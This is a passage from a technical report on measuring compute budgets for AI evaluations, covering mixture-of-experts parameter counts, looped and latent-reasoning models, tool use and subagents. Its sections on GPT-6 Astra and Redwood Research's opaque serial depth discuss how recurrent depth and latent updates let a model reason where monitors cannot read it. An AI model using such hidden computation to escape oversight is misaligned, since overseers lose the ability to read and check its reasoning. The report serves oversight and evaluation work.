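A cap on FLOPs would allow the mixture-of-experts model a third more tokens than the dense one, while a cap on chip time would allow it only about a third as many. Such high speeds are possible only with large batches of requests, and mixture-of-experts models lose their advantage at large batch sizes, according to the formula.

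Verma notes that the comparison has limits. The models differ in more than their design, and the memory figures include space that the serving software reserves. The scores differ by only three problems. Both models also score close to the maximum, so this test can't show what the extra 26 billion parameters add on harder questions.

Alfarizy and colleagues tested single requests on small devices, where active parameters should predict speed better. This held on a laptop, where OLMoE, with 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters active, generated 114.5 tokens per second. A dense model with 1 billion parameters generated 127.4, and one with 1.5 billion generated 88.0. On a small computing board with 8 gigabytes of memory, OLMoE was slightly slower than the 1.5-billion-parameter model and used all the available memory.

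The paper concludes that inference cost on such limited hardware tracks total parameters. This is true of memory but not entirely of speed, because OLMoE still ran about 50 percent faster on the board than a dense model with 2 billion parameters. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* also supports using active parameters to estimate speed for single users. It reports that the full DeepSeek-V3 runs at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server costing about $10,000, while dense models of around 70 billion parameters typically stay below 10 on similar hardware.

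### Which parameters a cap should count

Suppose an evaluator gives the dense 70-billion-parameter model 100,000 tokens and wants to give DeepSeek-V3 an equal budget. Weighting tokens by active parameters gives DeepSeek-V3 about 189,000 tokens, weighting them by total parameters gives it about 10,400, and counting every token equally gives it 100,000. The choice can change the budget by a factor of 18, far more than any difference between tokenizers in English text.

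The case for counting active parameters is that they measure the work a model does during the task, which is what an inference budget limits. They also seem to matter most for reasoning. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained families of models with different numbers of total and active parameters. Among models that predicted their training text equally well, those with more active computation reasoned more accurately. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation at inference changed this.

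*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) held active parameters fixed and added experts. The models kept getting better at recalling memorised information, but their reasoning stopped improving. The paper also proves that a slightly wider dense model can solve some graph problems that no number of experts of a given width can solve.

Small models can partly make up for this by generating more tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models: Pro, with 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion, and Flash, with 13 billion out of 284 billion. Flash achieves comparable results on reasoning tasks when it has a larger thinking budget. A cap weighted by active parameters provides that larger budget, because it allows Flash 3.8 tokens for every token Pro gets. Flash still scores lower on tests of knowledge and on the more complex agent tasks.

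That gap in knowledge is the main argument for counting total parameters. A model that remembers a fact doesn't have to search for it or work it out, so each of its tokens can achieve more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 41 percent for active parameters.

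Total parameters also predict general performance. Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026), in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters and measured their loss, the error in predicting text. Total parameters explained 93 percent of the variation in loss (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 64 percent for active parameters. By their fitted formula, doubling a whole model lowers the loss by about 3.5 percent, and doubling only the number of experts, which adds almost no arithmetic per token, lowers it by about 2 percent. Under a cap that counts active parameters, a developer could therefore get more than half of the gain from a larger model without using more of the cap.

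A cap on active parameters therefore gives developers a reason to add experts. In more than 2,000 training runs, Li and colleagues found that performance kept improving with total parameters at the same FLOPs per token, even when the experts held 128 times as many parameters as a token used. The largest of these models had 6.6 billion parameters, so the pattern may weaken at the scale of current products. Memory limits how many experts a developer can add, but the cap doesn't count memory.

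Even so, total parameters are a poor basis for an inference budget. A test with a cap is supposed to show what different systems achieve with equal computation, so a system shouldn't get a smaller allowance because it knows more. Parameter counts also don't measure capability reliably. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's base version matches that of V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the total parameters and a quarter of the active ones.

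Total parameters also overstate how much memory one task uses, because all requests in a batch share the same weights. An evaluator or regulator concerned about memory can count chip-hours instead, which account for it directly.

Plain token counts are easier to use than counts weighted by active or total parameters because they don't require knowing a model's size. When model sizes are published, weighting by active parameters gives a better comparison, since a plain token cap allows DeepSeek-V3 over four times as much arithmetic as the dense 8-billion-parameter model. The evaluator should publish total parameters next to the result, so readers can see when a much larger store of knowledge accounts for part of a system's score.

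### Models without a single active count

In some new designs, the number of active parameters depends on what the model is doing. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion per token when it reads a prompt and 16 billion when it writes. The keys and values for its upper 20 layers come directly from the output of the lower 20, so most prompt tokens can skip the upper layers.

This matters for agents because they read far more than they write. If the earlier 50-call agent ran on this model with no cache between calls, it would read 2.45 million tokens and write 100,000. That takes about 4.2 × 10^16 FLOPs, excluding attention. An evaluator who applied the 16 billion figure to every token would get 8.2 × 10^16, nearly twice as much.

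The total parameter count is ambiguous too, because the model has 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in lookup tables, from which it fetches a few entries based on the last two to four tokens. The tables add knowledge but very little arithmetic, and a server can keep them in ordinary memory outside the AI chips.

Active parameter counts can also mislead when contexts are long, because they leave out the computation used by attention. V4-Pro has more active parameters than its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, but with a million tokens of context it needs only 27 percent as many FLOPs per token, because its form of attention takes less computation. DeepSeek calculates this figure in equivalents of 8-bit operations, so it isn't a plain count. Even so, weighting tokens only by active parameters would rank the two models in the wrong order for a very long task.

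### Closed models and mixed systems

Developers of the leading closed models publish neither count, so Li estimates total parameters from the share of factual questions a model answers correctly, calibrated on 93 open-weight models of known size. The 90 percent range extends about a factor of three in each direction, and the estimate is only a lower bound for models that often refuse to answer. Estimates from speed and price have a narrower range but can still be wrong by a factor of two or more, because they depend on assumptions about hardware and batches.

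Weighting a cap by active parameters also requires guessing what share of a closed model's parameters is active. Suppose Li's method puts a closed mixture-of-experts model at 1 trillion parameters, so the true figure is probably between 330 billion and 3 trillion. The DeepSeek models described here store between 18 and 35 times as many parameters in their main networks as they use to write a token. If the closed model's ratio is in the same range, it could have anywhere from about 10 billion to 170 billion active parameters. A FLOP budget based on such an estimate could be wrong by more than the difference between the 8-billion and 70-billion models, so a token cap is safer unless the developer discloses the active parameter count.

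A system can also divide one task among models of different sizes, so the tokens in each call need to be weighted by the model that processes them. Suppose the dense 70-billion model writes a plan of 20,000 tokens and the 8-billion model writes the other 80,000 tokens. Ignoring attention and the text the smaller model has to read, this takes 4.1 × 10^15 FLOPs, or 29 percent of the 1.4 × 10^16 the larger model would need to write everything. Both runs count as 100,000 tokens under a plain token cap, which gives developers a reason to use the largest model for every step, including easy ones. If the cap were 1.4 × 10^16 FLOPs instead, the smaller model could read the larger model's plan once and still write about 680,000 tokens.

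## Computation that produces no tokens: recurrent depth and latent reasoning

Multiplying active parameters by tokens gives the right amount of arithmetic only if each token passes through the network's layers once. A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs some layers several times before producing a token, so the arithmetic can grow many times over while the parameter and token counts stay the same. Other designs take whole reasoning steps without producing a token.

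### How a looped model works

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two opening layers, a shared block of four layers and two closing layers. To produce a token, it works as follows:

1. The opening layers convert the text so far into lists of numbers, called e.
2. The model fills a second set of lists, the state s₀, with random numbers.
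3. The shared block combines e with s₀ to compute a new state, s₁. It then combines e with s₁ to compute s₂, and so on for r loops.
4. The closing layers convert the last state into a probability for every possible next token.

With r loops, a token passes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers, which is 8 with one loop and 132 with 32 loops. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) gives the FLOPs per token as 2 × (N_once + r × N_rec), where N_once counts the parameters in the opening and closing layers and N_rec those in the shared block. In the model of Geiping and colleagues, each is about 1.5 billion, so one loop takes 6 billion FLOPs per token and 32 loops take 99 billion, as much as a dense model with about 50 billion parameters. Attention also runs in every loop and adds about 12 percent at any loop count when the context is 4,096 tokens, the length used in training.

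Writing 100,000 tokens would take 6 × 10^14 FLOPs with one loop and 9.9 × 10^15 with 32, or 16.5 times as many. Both runs would count equally toward a token cap. With 32 loops, the model does about 70 percent as much arithmetic as the dense 70-billion-parameter model, but has only a twentieth as many parameters.

Loops also take time and memory. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that the loops must run one after another and that standard software stores separate keys and values for each loop, so the KV cache grows with the loop count.

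### What extra loops bought

Geiping and colleagues trained their model on 800 billion tokens with a random number of loops, 32 on average, so that users can choose the number of loops when they run it. The table shows its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The FLOPs are calculated with the formula above.

| Loops | Layer passes per token | FLOPs per token | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
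| 1 | 8 | 6 billion | 34.9% |
| 4 | 20 | 15 billion | 57.2% |
| 8 | 36 | 27 billion | 66.1% |
| 16 | 68 | 51 billion | 68.4% |
| 32 | 132 | 99 billion | 69.9% |

Most of the gain comes from the first eight loops. Going from 8 to 32 multiplies the arithmetic by 3.7 and adds 3.8 points. School mathematics problems benefited more. Under the more lenient marking, the model solved none with one loop and 42 percent with 32. The useful number of loops also depends on the prompt. On a harder set of science questions, accuracy stopped rising after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples, and after about 32 loops when it contained 25 to 50 of them.

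The model is not especially strong for the amount of compute it uses. Geiping and colleagues rate it as roughly comparable to the first OLMo-7B, a dense model that needs about 14 billion FLOPs per token, a seventh of what their model needs. This is partly because OLMo-7B was trained on three times as much text.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes looping further with Ouro, a family of models from ByteDance and its academic partners. Ouro models run their entire stack of layers four times per token and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. The versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. But four passes through 1.4 or 2.6 billion parameters take about as much arithmetic as one pass through 5.6 or 10.4 billion. Ouro therefore needs less memory than the models it matches, but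 does somewhat more arithmetic per token.

Ouro also has an exit gate that estimates after each loop whether the model should stop. Suppose the gate gives a 30 percent chance of stopping after the first loop and, if the model continues, a 50 percent chance after the second. The cumulative chance is then 30 percent after one loop and 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 65 percent after two. If the threshold for stopping is 60 percent, the model uses the result of the second loop. Lowering the threshold reduces the computation behind each token, but the token count does not measure this change.

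The saving doesn't always happen in practice. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, found that the released Ouro software runs all four loops before picking one of the results. An evaluator who counted FLOPs only up to the chosen exit would underestimate the compute used.

### Loops against ordinary layers

Ouro's results come from comparisons with models trained on other data, so they don't isolate the effect of looping. *Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues, October 2026) removed that difference by training a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters and two dense models on the same 310 billion tokens. One dense model also had 1.4 billion parameters. The other had 3.9 billion and does as much arithmetic per token as the looped model does with three loops.

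| Model | Layer passes per token | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Expert knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 1.4 billion | 24 | 69.1% | 54.1% | 17.5% |
| Looped, 1 loop | 24 | 60.7% | 44.2% | 13.8% |
| Looped, 2 loops | 48 | 76.5% | 60.9% | 20.5% |
| Looped, 3 loops | 72 | 81.6% | 63.6% | 24.3% |
| Looped, 4 loops | 96 | 83.3% | 63.8% | 24.5% |
| Dense, 3.9 billion | 72 | 82.8% | 64.5% | 28.2% |

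With three loops, the looped model nearly matches the larger dense model in mathematics but scores four points lower on knowledge. This agrees with experiments on Ouro, in which looping left stored knowledge at about 2 bits per parameter but made the model better at combining facts. The fourth loop increases the number of layer passes by a third but barely raises the scores. In a separate run with eight loops, each of the last four changed the model's prediction error by about 0.01 or less. The looped model also trains with all four loops, so each training token takes about 4 times as much computation as in the small dense model and 1.4 times as much as in the large one.

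Schwethelm and colleagues measured what a loop is worth across 116 training runs. Every model had 20 layer passes per token, but those with more loops had fewer distinct layers, so models of the same width did nearly the same arithmetic. The researchers then fitted an effective size,

N_once + r^φ × N_rec.

If φ were 1, running a block r times would be as good as having r different blocks, and if it were 0, the extra loops would add nothing. The measured φ was 0.46. At that value, four loops make the shared block equivalent to one about 1.9 times its size but take 4 times the arithmetic, and eight loops make it equivalent to one about 2.6 times its size but take 8 times the arithmetic. A model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicts text as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with 1 billion.

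The value of φ also depends on training. A common shortcut, in which only the last few loops contribute to learning, lowers it to 0.38. Extra connections between loops raise it to 0.65. An evaluator can convert loops into FLOPs but, because φ varies, cannot convert loops into capability at a fixed rate.

These results imply that a developer under a token cap gains by adding loops, because the cap doesn't count their arithmetic. Under a FLOP cap, the same developer would often do better to spend the arithmetic on distinct layers. There are exceptions, such as the September 2026 results of *SMELT*. As Raschka describes them, looped mixture-of-experts models needed an estimated 6.8 to 18 percent less training compute than ordinary ones to reach the same error. This is compatible with the findings of Schwethelm and colleagues, whose looped models had fewer parameters than the ordinary ones, because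 *SMELT* added experts to its looped models until the parameter counts matched.

A developer can also add loops to a finished model. Marchenko and colleagues did this with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an open-weight model. Running its layers again without other changes made its predictions worse. They fixed this by mixing some of the original input into each later loop, in a proportion set by one trained number. The conversion took less than 1 percent of the computation used in Qwen's original training. On most benchmarks, the converted model with two loops beat a version given the same extra training without loops. A third loop brought almost no improvement. Qwen3-4B-Base, which needs somewhat more arithmetic per token, remained stronger.

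### Reasoning steps that leave no text

A looped model still writes a token at the end of each forward pass, but some latent reasoning systems don't. Coconut, a method from Meta, feeds the internal state at the end of a pass back in as the next input, in place of a token. The model can repeat this many times before it returns to writing text. Each repetition takes a full forward pass, but a harness that counts only text would leave all of them out.

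One remedy is to count each latent update as one token. Suppose a model makes 1 latent update, produces 2 special tokens that mark the start and end of the latent phase, and writes 28 tokens of text. The total is 31. If it made 1,000 latent updates and wrote the same text, the total would be 1,030, while a count of the text alone would still be 28.

The provider should already have the number of latent steps. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) notes that latent steps like Coconut's take up room in the context just as written reasoning does, so the server has to keep track of them. Looping layers takes up no extra room. Counting tokens and latent steps together therefore ties the budget to the number of forward passes again, but a pass with 32 loops still counts the same as a pass with one.

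Some designs feed the model's internal state back in along with text. Raschka describes one, the full-bandwidth transformer, in which each pass receives both the latest token and the internal state from the previous pass. Every pass produces a token, so counting tokens still gives the correct number of passes. A 1-billion-parameter base model with this design wrote shorter reasoning on a set of mathematics problems without losing accuracy, but the effect disappeared after further training to follow instructions. The design's developers did not test whether adding ordinary layers would shorten the reasoning as much.

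### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

Looping became a public issue on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) reported that the model uses recurrent depth. The forum essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* says the report compared the technique to that of Geiping and colleagues and added that OpenAI limits its use to keep the model's written reasoning legible.

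OpenAI has not confirmed the design in its own publications. *Path to Astra* (2026), published the same day, mentions extra monitoring of the model's reasoning but not looping, and *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, doesn't mention looping either. The closest thing to an official statement is a post by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who called the reporting confused and wrote that the depth of the computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

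Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited how much it uses looping. That would confirm the use of looping, but Pachocki's post doesn't include that statement. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra loops some layers, but notes that the post would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. The number of loops is unknown, though the forum essay guesses three or four.

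Kahn also says that looped models have matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. The controlled comparisons above don't support that large a reduction in arithmetic, although loops can cut the memory needed for weights by that much.

Two observations suggest that Astra does more per token than earlier models. OpenAI says Astra wrote working attacks for recent software flaws more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, with far fewer output tokens. In *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a forum author suppressed the reasoning of several models and checked that they had used no reasoning tokens. At a 50 percent success rate, Astra could then handle tasks about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. A larger network or better training could explain both results just as well as loops.

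This uncertainty makes benchmark results with token caps harder to interpret. If Astra loops its layers, part of its lead over Claude Fable 5.2 at equal token counts in *OWE-Bench* may come from more computation per token, and readers can't tell how much from the token counts.

### Which limits catch the hidden work

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure that covers both loops and latent updates. It is the length of the longest chain of operations that a system performs without passing through readable text. Each operation combines two 32-bit numbers into one. For a standard model, the depth of a forward pass is roughly

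layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ context + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. Loops multiply the depth of the layers they repeat, and consecutive latent updates multiply the depth of the whole pass. Written reasoning adds nothing, however long it is, because every token starts a new chain.

The table gives several measures for the model of Geiping and colleagues, which has a width of 5,280, across 4,000 forward passes. The third run is hypothetical because the model was not trained to make latent updates this way. The FLOP counts exclude attention.

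| Run | Text tokens | Tokens and latent updates | FLOPs | Depth without text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens, 1 loop | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2.4 × 10^13 | 650 |
| 4,000 tokens, 32 loops | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4.0 × 10^14 | 10,700 |
| 3,900 latent updates, then 100 tokens, 1 loop | 100 | 4,000 | 2.4 × 10^13 | 2.5 million |

A text-token cap misses the extra work in the second run and nearly all the work in the third. Counting latent updates corrects only the third run. FLOPs measure the work correctly in all three. Depth reflects both kinds of hidden work, but it is a poor budget on its own because it measures the length of the hidden chain and not how much runs in parallel. Doubling a model's width roughly quadruples the arithmetic in its layers but adds only 4 operations per layer to the depth. Redwood Research designed the depth measure to show how much reasoning a model can do where nobody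 can read it, and for that purpose the chain's length matters more than its width.

A time limit covers both kinds of hidden work too, since loops and latent updates must run in sequence. Marchenko and colleagues found that their looped model generated text as fast as a dense model that does the same arithmetic per token. Using an early loop to draft tokens and the later loops to check them made their model up to 1.65 times as fast. Elapsed time still depends on factors such as the provider's hardware and other users' traffic.

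A cap on loops is the simplest addition to a token budget, and it works well for a single model. With a cap of 8 loops, 100,000 tokens on Geiping and colleagues' model take at most 2.7 × 10^15 FLOPs, excluding attention. A loop cap works badly for comparing models, because the work per loop varies between them. One loop covers 4 layers in Geiping and colleagues' model, 22 in Nanbeige4.2-3B (another open-weight model), and 48 in the larger Ouro model. Four loops of that Ouro model take 192 layer passes, more than the 132 that Geiping and colleagues' model takes for 32 loops. A loop cap also doesn't limit latent updates.

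How badly a token cap fails therefore depends on the design. Recent looped models use few loops, with two in Nanbeige and four in Ouro. At those counts, a token takes at most four times the arithmetic it would without loops. That is less than the almost ninefold gap between dense models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which evaluators who use plain token caps already accept. For comparisons between different models, a small, fixed number of loops strengthens the case for weighting tokens by computation, but it hardly justifies abandoning token caps that were tolerable before.

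Token caps limit work even less reliably when the number of loops can change. This weakens one of the better arguments for them, which is that equal counts mean roughly equal work for a single model. An operator of a model like Geiping and colleagues' can raise the loops from 8 to 32 and multiply the work by 3.7 under the same cap. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in the forum essay, raised the possibility that OpenAI has set Astra's loop count low and could easily increase it. Pachocki's statement would still be true in that case. The model itself can also vary the number. When Geiping and colleagues let theirs stop as soon as another loop barely changed its prediction, it ran 3.5 more loops per token on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics.

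If a model ran long chains of latent updates, a cap on text tokens would barely limit its computation, because the amount of uncounted computation has no fixed relation to the length of the text. An evaluator would then need a FLOP count from the provider or, failing that, a time limit.

### What a provider would have to disclose

The converted unit described earlier already requires the sizes of the ordinary and looped layers and the number of loops. For the designs described here, a provider would also have to state:

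- the loops the chips actually ran for each token, including any after the one whose result the model used
- the number of latent updates, and whether the reported token count includes them
- the highest number of loops at which the model still works well, so that evaluators know how far the setting could rise
- whether the number of loops changes with the effort level, the price or the load on the server

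Redwood Research asks for similar figures on depth: the maximum in use, how depth varies, and the maximum feasible. Companies can calculate these from the design alone, before training begins. A depth figure also reveals less than a full description of the layers would, but a FLOP budget still requires parameter counts.

The EU may already have a channel for reporting some of this. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), its code of practice has developers report to the AI Office on how well others can monitor their models' reasoning. Those reports would not necessarily include loop counts or FLOPs.

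Pachocki's statement bounds Astra's depth only relative to GPT-4, another closed model, and doesn't give the number of loops or the number of parameters they reuse. Redwood Research adds that even doubling depth through looping would equal years of growth in ordinary models. From this statement, an evaluator with a budget of 100,000 tokens can infer that a hidden chain of millions of operations is unlikely, but can't calculate how many FLOPs those tokens take.

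## Computation outside the metered model: tools, code and subagents

Loops and latent updates run inside the model whose tokens the budget counts, but much of an agent's work happens elsewhere, in programs it writes, search engines, databases, other models and subagents. Subagents are agents that start with their own context and send back a report. An agent can also reuse results computed in earlier tasks, before the budget began.

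In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) timed ten kinds of agent application. In five of them, tools and environments took most of the time or about as much time as the model did. The virtual desktop took over 70 percent of the time for an agent that operates desktop programs, and experiments took 90 percent for one that does machine-learning research. *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that on software tasks, the model took 40 to 45 percent of the time, tools took 13 to 24 percent, and starting the agent and its working environment took the rest.

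The share of time spent on tools doesn't measure their share of computation, because a tool may just be waiting for a web page to load. But some tools do a lot of computing, and some are neural networks. In the web-research application that Chang and colleagues tested, a separate model turned documents into lists of numbers so that the agent could search them by meaning. One request involved about 5,000 of these lists. That model runs forward passes but generates no tokens.

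### An hour of computing for 400 tokens

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model writes a 400-token script that runs for an hour and returns 100 tokens of results. If the processor performs 10^15 FLOPs per second, about the rated peak of an H100, the script uses 10^15 × 3,600 = 3.6 × 10^18 FLOPs. That is about 257 times the 1.4 × 10^16 in the running example, and as much as the model would use to process 25.7 million tokens. The model uses only 7 × 10^13 FLOPs for the 500 tokens it writes and reads.

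The table compares this run with one that uses 60 processors for the same hour. It assumes a rent of $2 per processor-hour, as before. The token prices, $8 per million for input and $40 per million for output, are from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| What the budget counts | 1 processor | 60 processors |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written and read | 500 | 500 |
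| Elapsed time | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Money, with rented processors | $2.02 | $120.02 |
| Money, with processors the company owns | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| FLOPs in the model | 7 × 10^13 | 7 × 10^13 |
| FLOPs in the model and the script | 3.6 × 10^18 | 2.2 × 10^20 |

A token budget counts the text a tool returns, regardless of how long the tool ran, and the countdown in Anthropic's task budgets works the same way. A time limit counts the time spent waiting for the tool but not the number of machines the tool uses. A dollar budget covers both, but only if the processors are billed to the same account as the model.

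A dollar budget can also include charges for idle machines. Chang and colleagues estimate that over 99 percent of the research agent's cost comes from its sandbox, the isolated environment where its programs run, which in this case includes graphics processors. Providers bill for a sandbox even when it is idle between the model's instructions, so a slower model makes the same experiments more expensive.

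A database search can keep a server busy while performing hardly any floating-point operations, because it mostly compares and moves data. Processor-hours, which work like the chip-hours described earlier, measure this kind of work better than FLOPs.

### When outside computation adds capability

A FLOP in a script is not worth the same as a FLOP in the model. Computation outside the model helps most when a program can run a search, simulate a system or check an answer, because the model then only has to describe the procedure. At 10 billion combinations per second, a program can try every setting of 40 on-off switches, about 1.1 trillion combinations, in under two minutes. A model could never write them all out. But adding ten switches multiplies the number of combinations by 1,024, and the search then takes 31 hours. At that point, an idea that rules out most of the combinations, which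 the program can't produce, helps more than adding processors.

In programming tests by Yang and colleagues, choosing among candidate programs by running them gave more correct submissions than having a model choose, and it cut the cost of model calls by 12 to 49 percent. The tests covered 500 pairings of a task and a model, with three candidates for each. When the model read the candidates and picked one, 376 submissions were correct. When software ran them on the task's public examples and kept the one that passed the most, 453 were correct. Most of the difference came from cases in which the model failed to return a usable choice. Submitting the first available candidate in those cases raised the model's total to 437, which reduced the advantage of execution to 16 correct submissions, or about 3 percentage points.

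Developers often publish scores with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The figures for the first three models in the table come from R&D World (2026), and those for the other two come from the software company Vellum. Both took them from the developers' own reports.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
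| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

Models that do better without tools gain less from them. Stronger models may already know much of what a search would find, or the questions they still get wrong may be ones that neither searching nor calculating can answer.

These gains don't isolate the effect of running code. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of how Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, lists web search, code execution and up to 3 million tokens of context in the version with tools. McFadyen and colleagues found that extra tokens can raise scores on this test even without tools. A web search can also find a published answer, so Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the test, had another model review the transcripts and marked an answer wrong if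 the model had looked it up.

Machine-learning research benefits more clearly, since a researcher can't tell whether most ideas work without trying them. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, 18 models worked unaided on a contest to find faster ways of training a small language model. Claude Fable 5 closed about 41 percent of the gap between the starting point and the human record in the first 24 hours, and 81.7 percent in 8.7 days. The model proposes changes to a program, and training runs determine which ones are kept, so a cap on the model's tokens would not cover those runs.

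Computation outside the model adds little when the task depends on judgement or when nobody can write down what a correct result looks like. It also adds little when the program answers the wrong question. Simulating a bridge under the wrong load, for example, can use as much processor time as simulating it under the right one.

### Subagents

A harness usually starts a subagent through a tool call, which looks like any other in the lead agent's conversation. Suppose the lead agent writes a 500-token brief. The subagent reads the brief and 500,000 tokens of documents, writes 20,000 tokens, and returns 2,000 of those as a report. The lead agent's conversation grows by 2,500 tokens, while the two agents together read and write about 523,000, even if the subagent never re-reads anything.

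Systems with subagents often score higher, but they also use more tokens. Anthropic's research system, in which Claude Opus 4 directed subagents running Claude Sonnet 4, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent in the company's internal tests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*. Willison, in *Anthropic*, his notes on the system, quotes the company's estimate that single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, which is nearly four times the single-agent figure. R&D World reports smaller gains for newer models on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, with scores rising from 88.0 to 93.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5 and from 84.3 to 88.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8.

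Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single-agent and multi-agent systems the same number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that require several facts in sequence. With 500 tokens, a single agent answered 39 percent correctly on average, and five multi-agent designs answered between 31 and 38 percent. With 100 tokens, several multi-agent designs did better than the single agent, but that was too few tokens for any of the systems to reason usefully. The budget left out prompts and final answers, which take more tokens in multi-agent systems, so the comparison if anything favored the multi-agent designs.

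Tran and Kiela explain the result with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. A message that one agent writes from its context can't contain more information about the right answer than the context itself, so an ideal single agent with the whole context does at least as well as one that sees only the messages. Real models use long or cluttered contexts imperfectly, so dividing the material can help. That probably explains much of the gain on BrowseComp, where one problem can require reading about 31 million tokens, far more than fits in one context.

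Using cheaper subagents can also reduce the total cost. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that Claude Fable 5, directing workers that run the smaller Sonnet 5, achieved 96 percent of its solo performance on BrowseComp at 46 percent of the cost. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Multi-Agent Orchestration*, a blog post by a company that sells add-ons for Anthropic's coding agent, puts the cost per problem at $18.53 with the subagents and $40.56 without them. On an easier subset that requires reading about 370,000 tokens per problem, an Anthropic engineer found that delegation raised the cost by 60 percent without improving performance.

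The difference comes from the cost of handing work over. The lead agent's brief and the worker's report are each billed twice, once when written and once when read. If each is 2,000 tokens long, Claude Fast puts the total at $0.144. At the introductory price, having Sonnet 5 read instead of Fable 5 saves $8 per million tokens, a saving that a plain token cap doesn't measure. Delegation therefore saves money only if the worker takes over more than about 18,000 tokens of reading.

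Elapsed time may capture more of this work than one might expect. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.7 million model requests from a commercial agent platform. Among requests that branched off from the same earlier request, only 0.225 percent of pairs ran at the same time. If other platforms are similar, most branches today run one after another, so elapsed time includes the time each one takes. That could change quickly if operators start running subagents in parallel.

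### Results saved from earlier tasks

Agents repeat one another's searches. Chang and colleagues examined 373,678 queries from a commercial search agent and found that 27 percent of the distinct queries appeared more than once and made up 67.3 percent of all search calls. A server that caches the results can answer a repeated query without searching again. In a trial, caching removed 35.2 percent of the redundant calls and cut total search time by 19.3 percent.

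A stored search result contains the same text as a fresh one, so reusing it saves time and search fees but not tokens. Under a time or dollar cap, an agent tested in the afternoon could therefore get further than an identical agent tested that morning, because it can reuse the morning's search results.

Saved notes and programs also affect how many tokens a task uses. Suppose an agent spends 5 million tokens investigating a large program and saves a summary that the next agent can read for only 2,000 tokens. If 100 tasks use the summary, each one's equal share of the original work is 50,000 tokens, but when the first task ends, nobody knows how many later tasks will use it. In *The price of AI is not the cost of AI*, Bellio (2026) likewise argues that when several projects in a company share a cost, someone has to choose an explicit rule for dividing it.

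The cleanest rule for a test is to start every run with empty storage or give every system the same saved files. If an evaluator is testing an agent that learns from earlier tasks, the budget should cover the whole series of tasks. Counting the full 5 million tokens toward the first task and 2,000 toward each later one also gives the right total, although it makes the first task appear to need unusually many tokens.

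### Where to draw the boundary

A budget in any unit needs a rule for what counts as part of the task. Suppose a lead agent uses 100,000 tokens, its two subagents use 150,000 each, and one subagent starts the one-hour script on a rented processor. All three agents run on the 70-billion-parameter model at $1 per million tokens. The FLOP counts leave out attention.

| Boundary | Tokens | FLOPs | Cost |
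|---|---|---|---|
| The lead agent's model calls | 100,000 | 1.4 × 10^16 | $0.10 |
| All model calls through the harness | 400,000 | 5.6 × 10^16 | $0.40 |
| The whole task, with everything it started | 400,000 | 3.7 × 10^18 | $2.40 |

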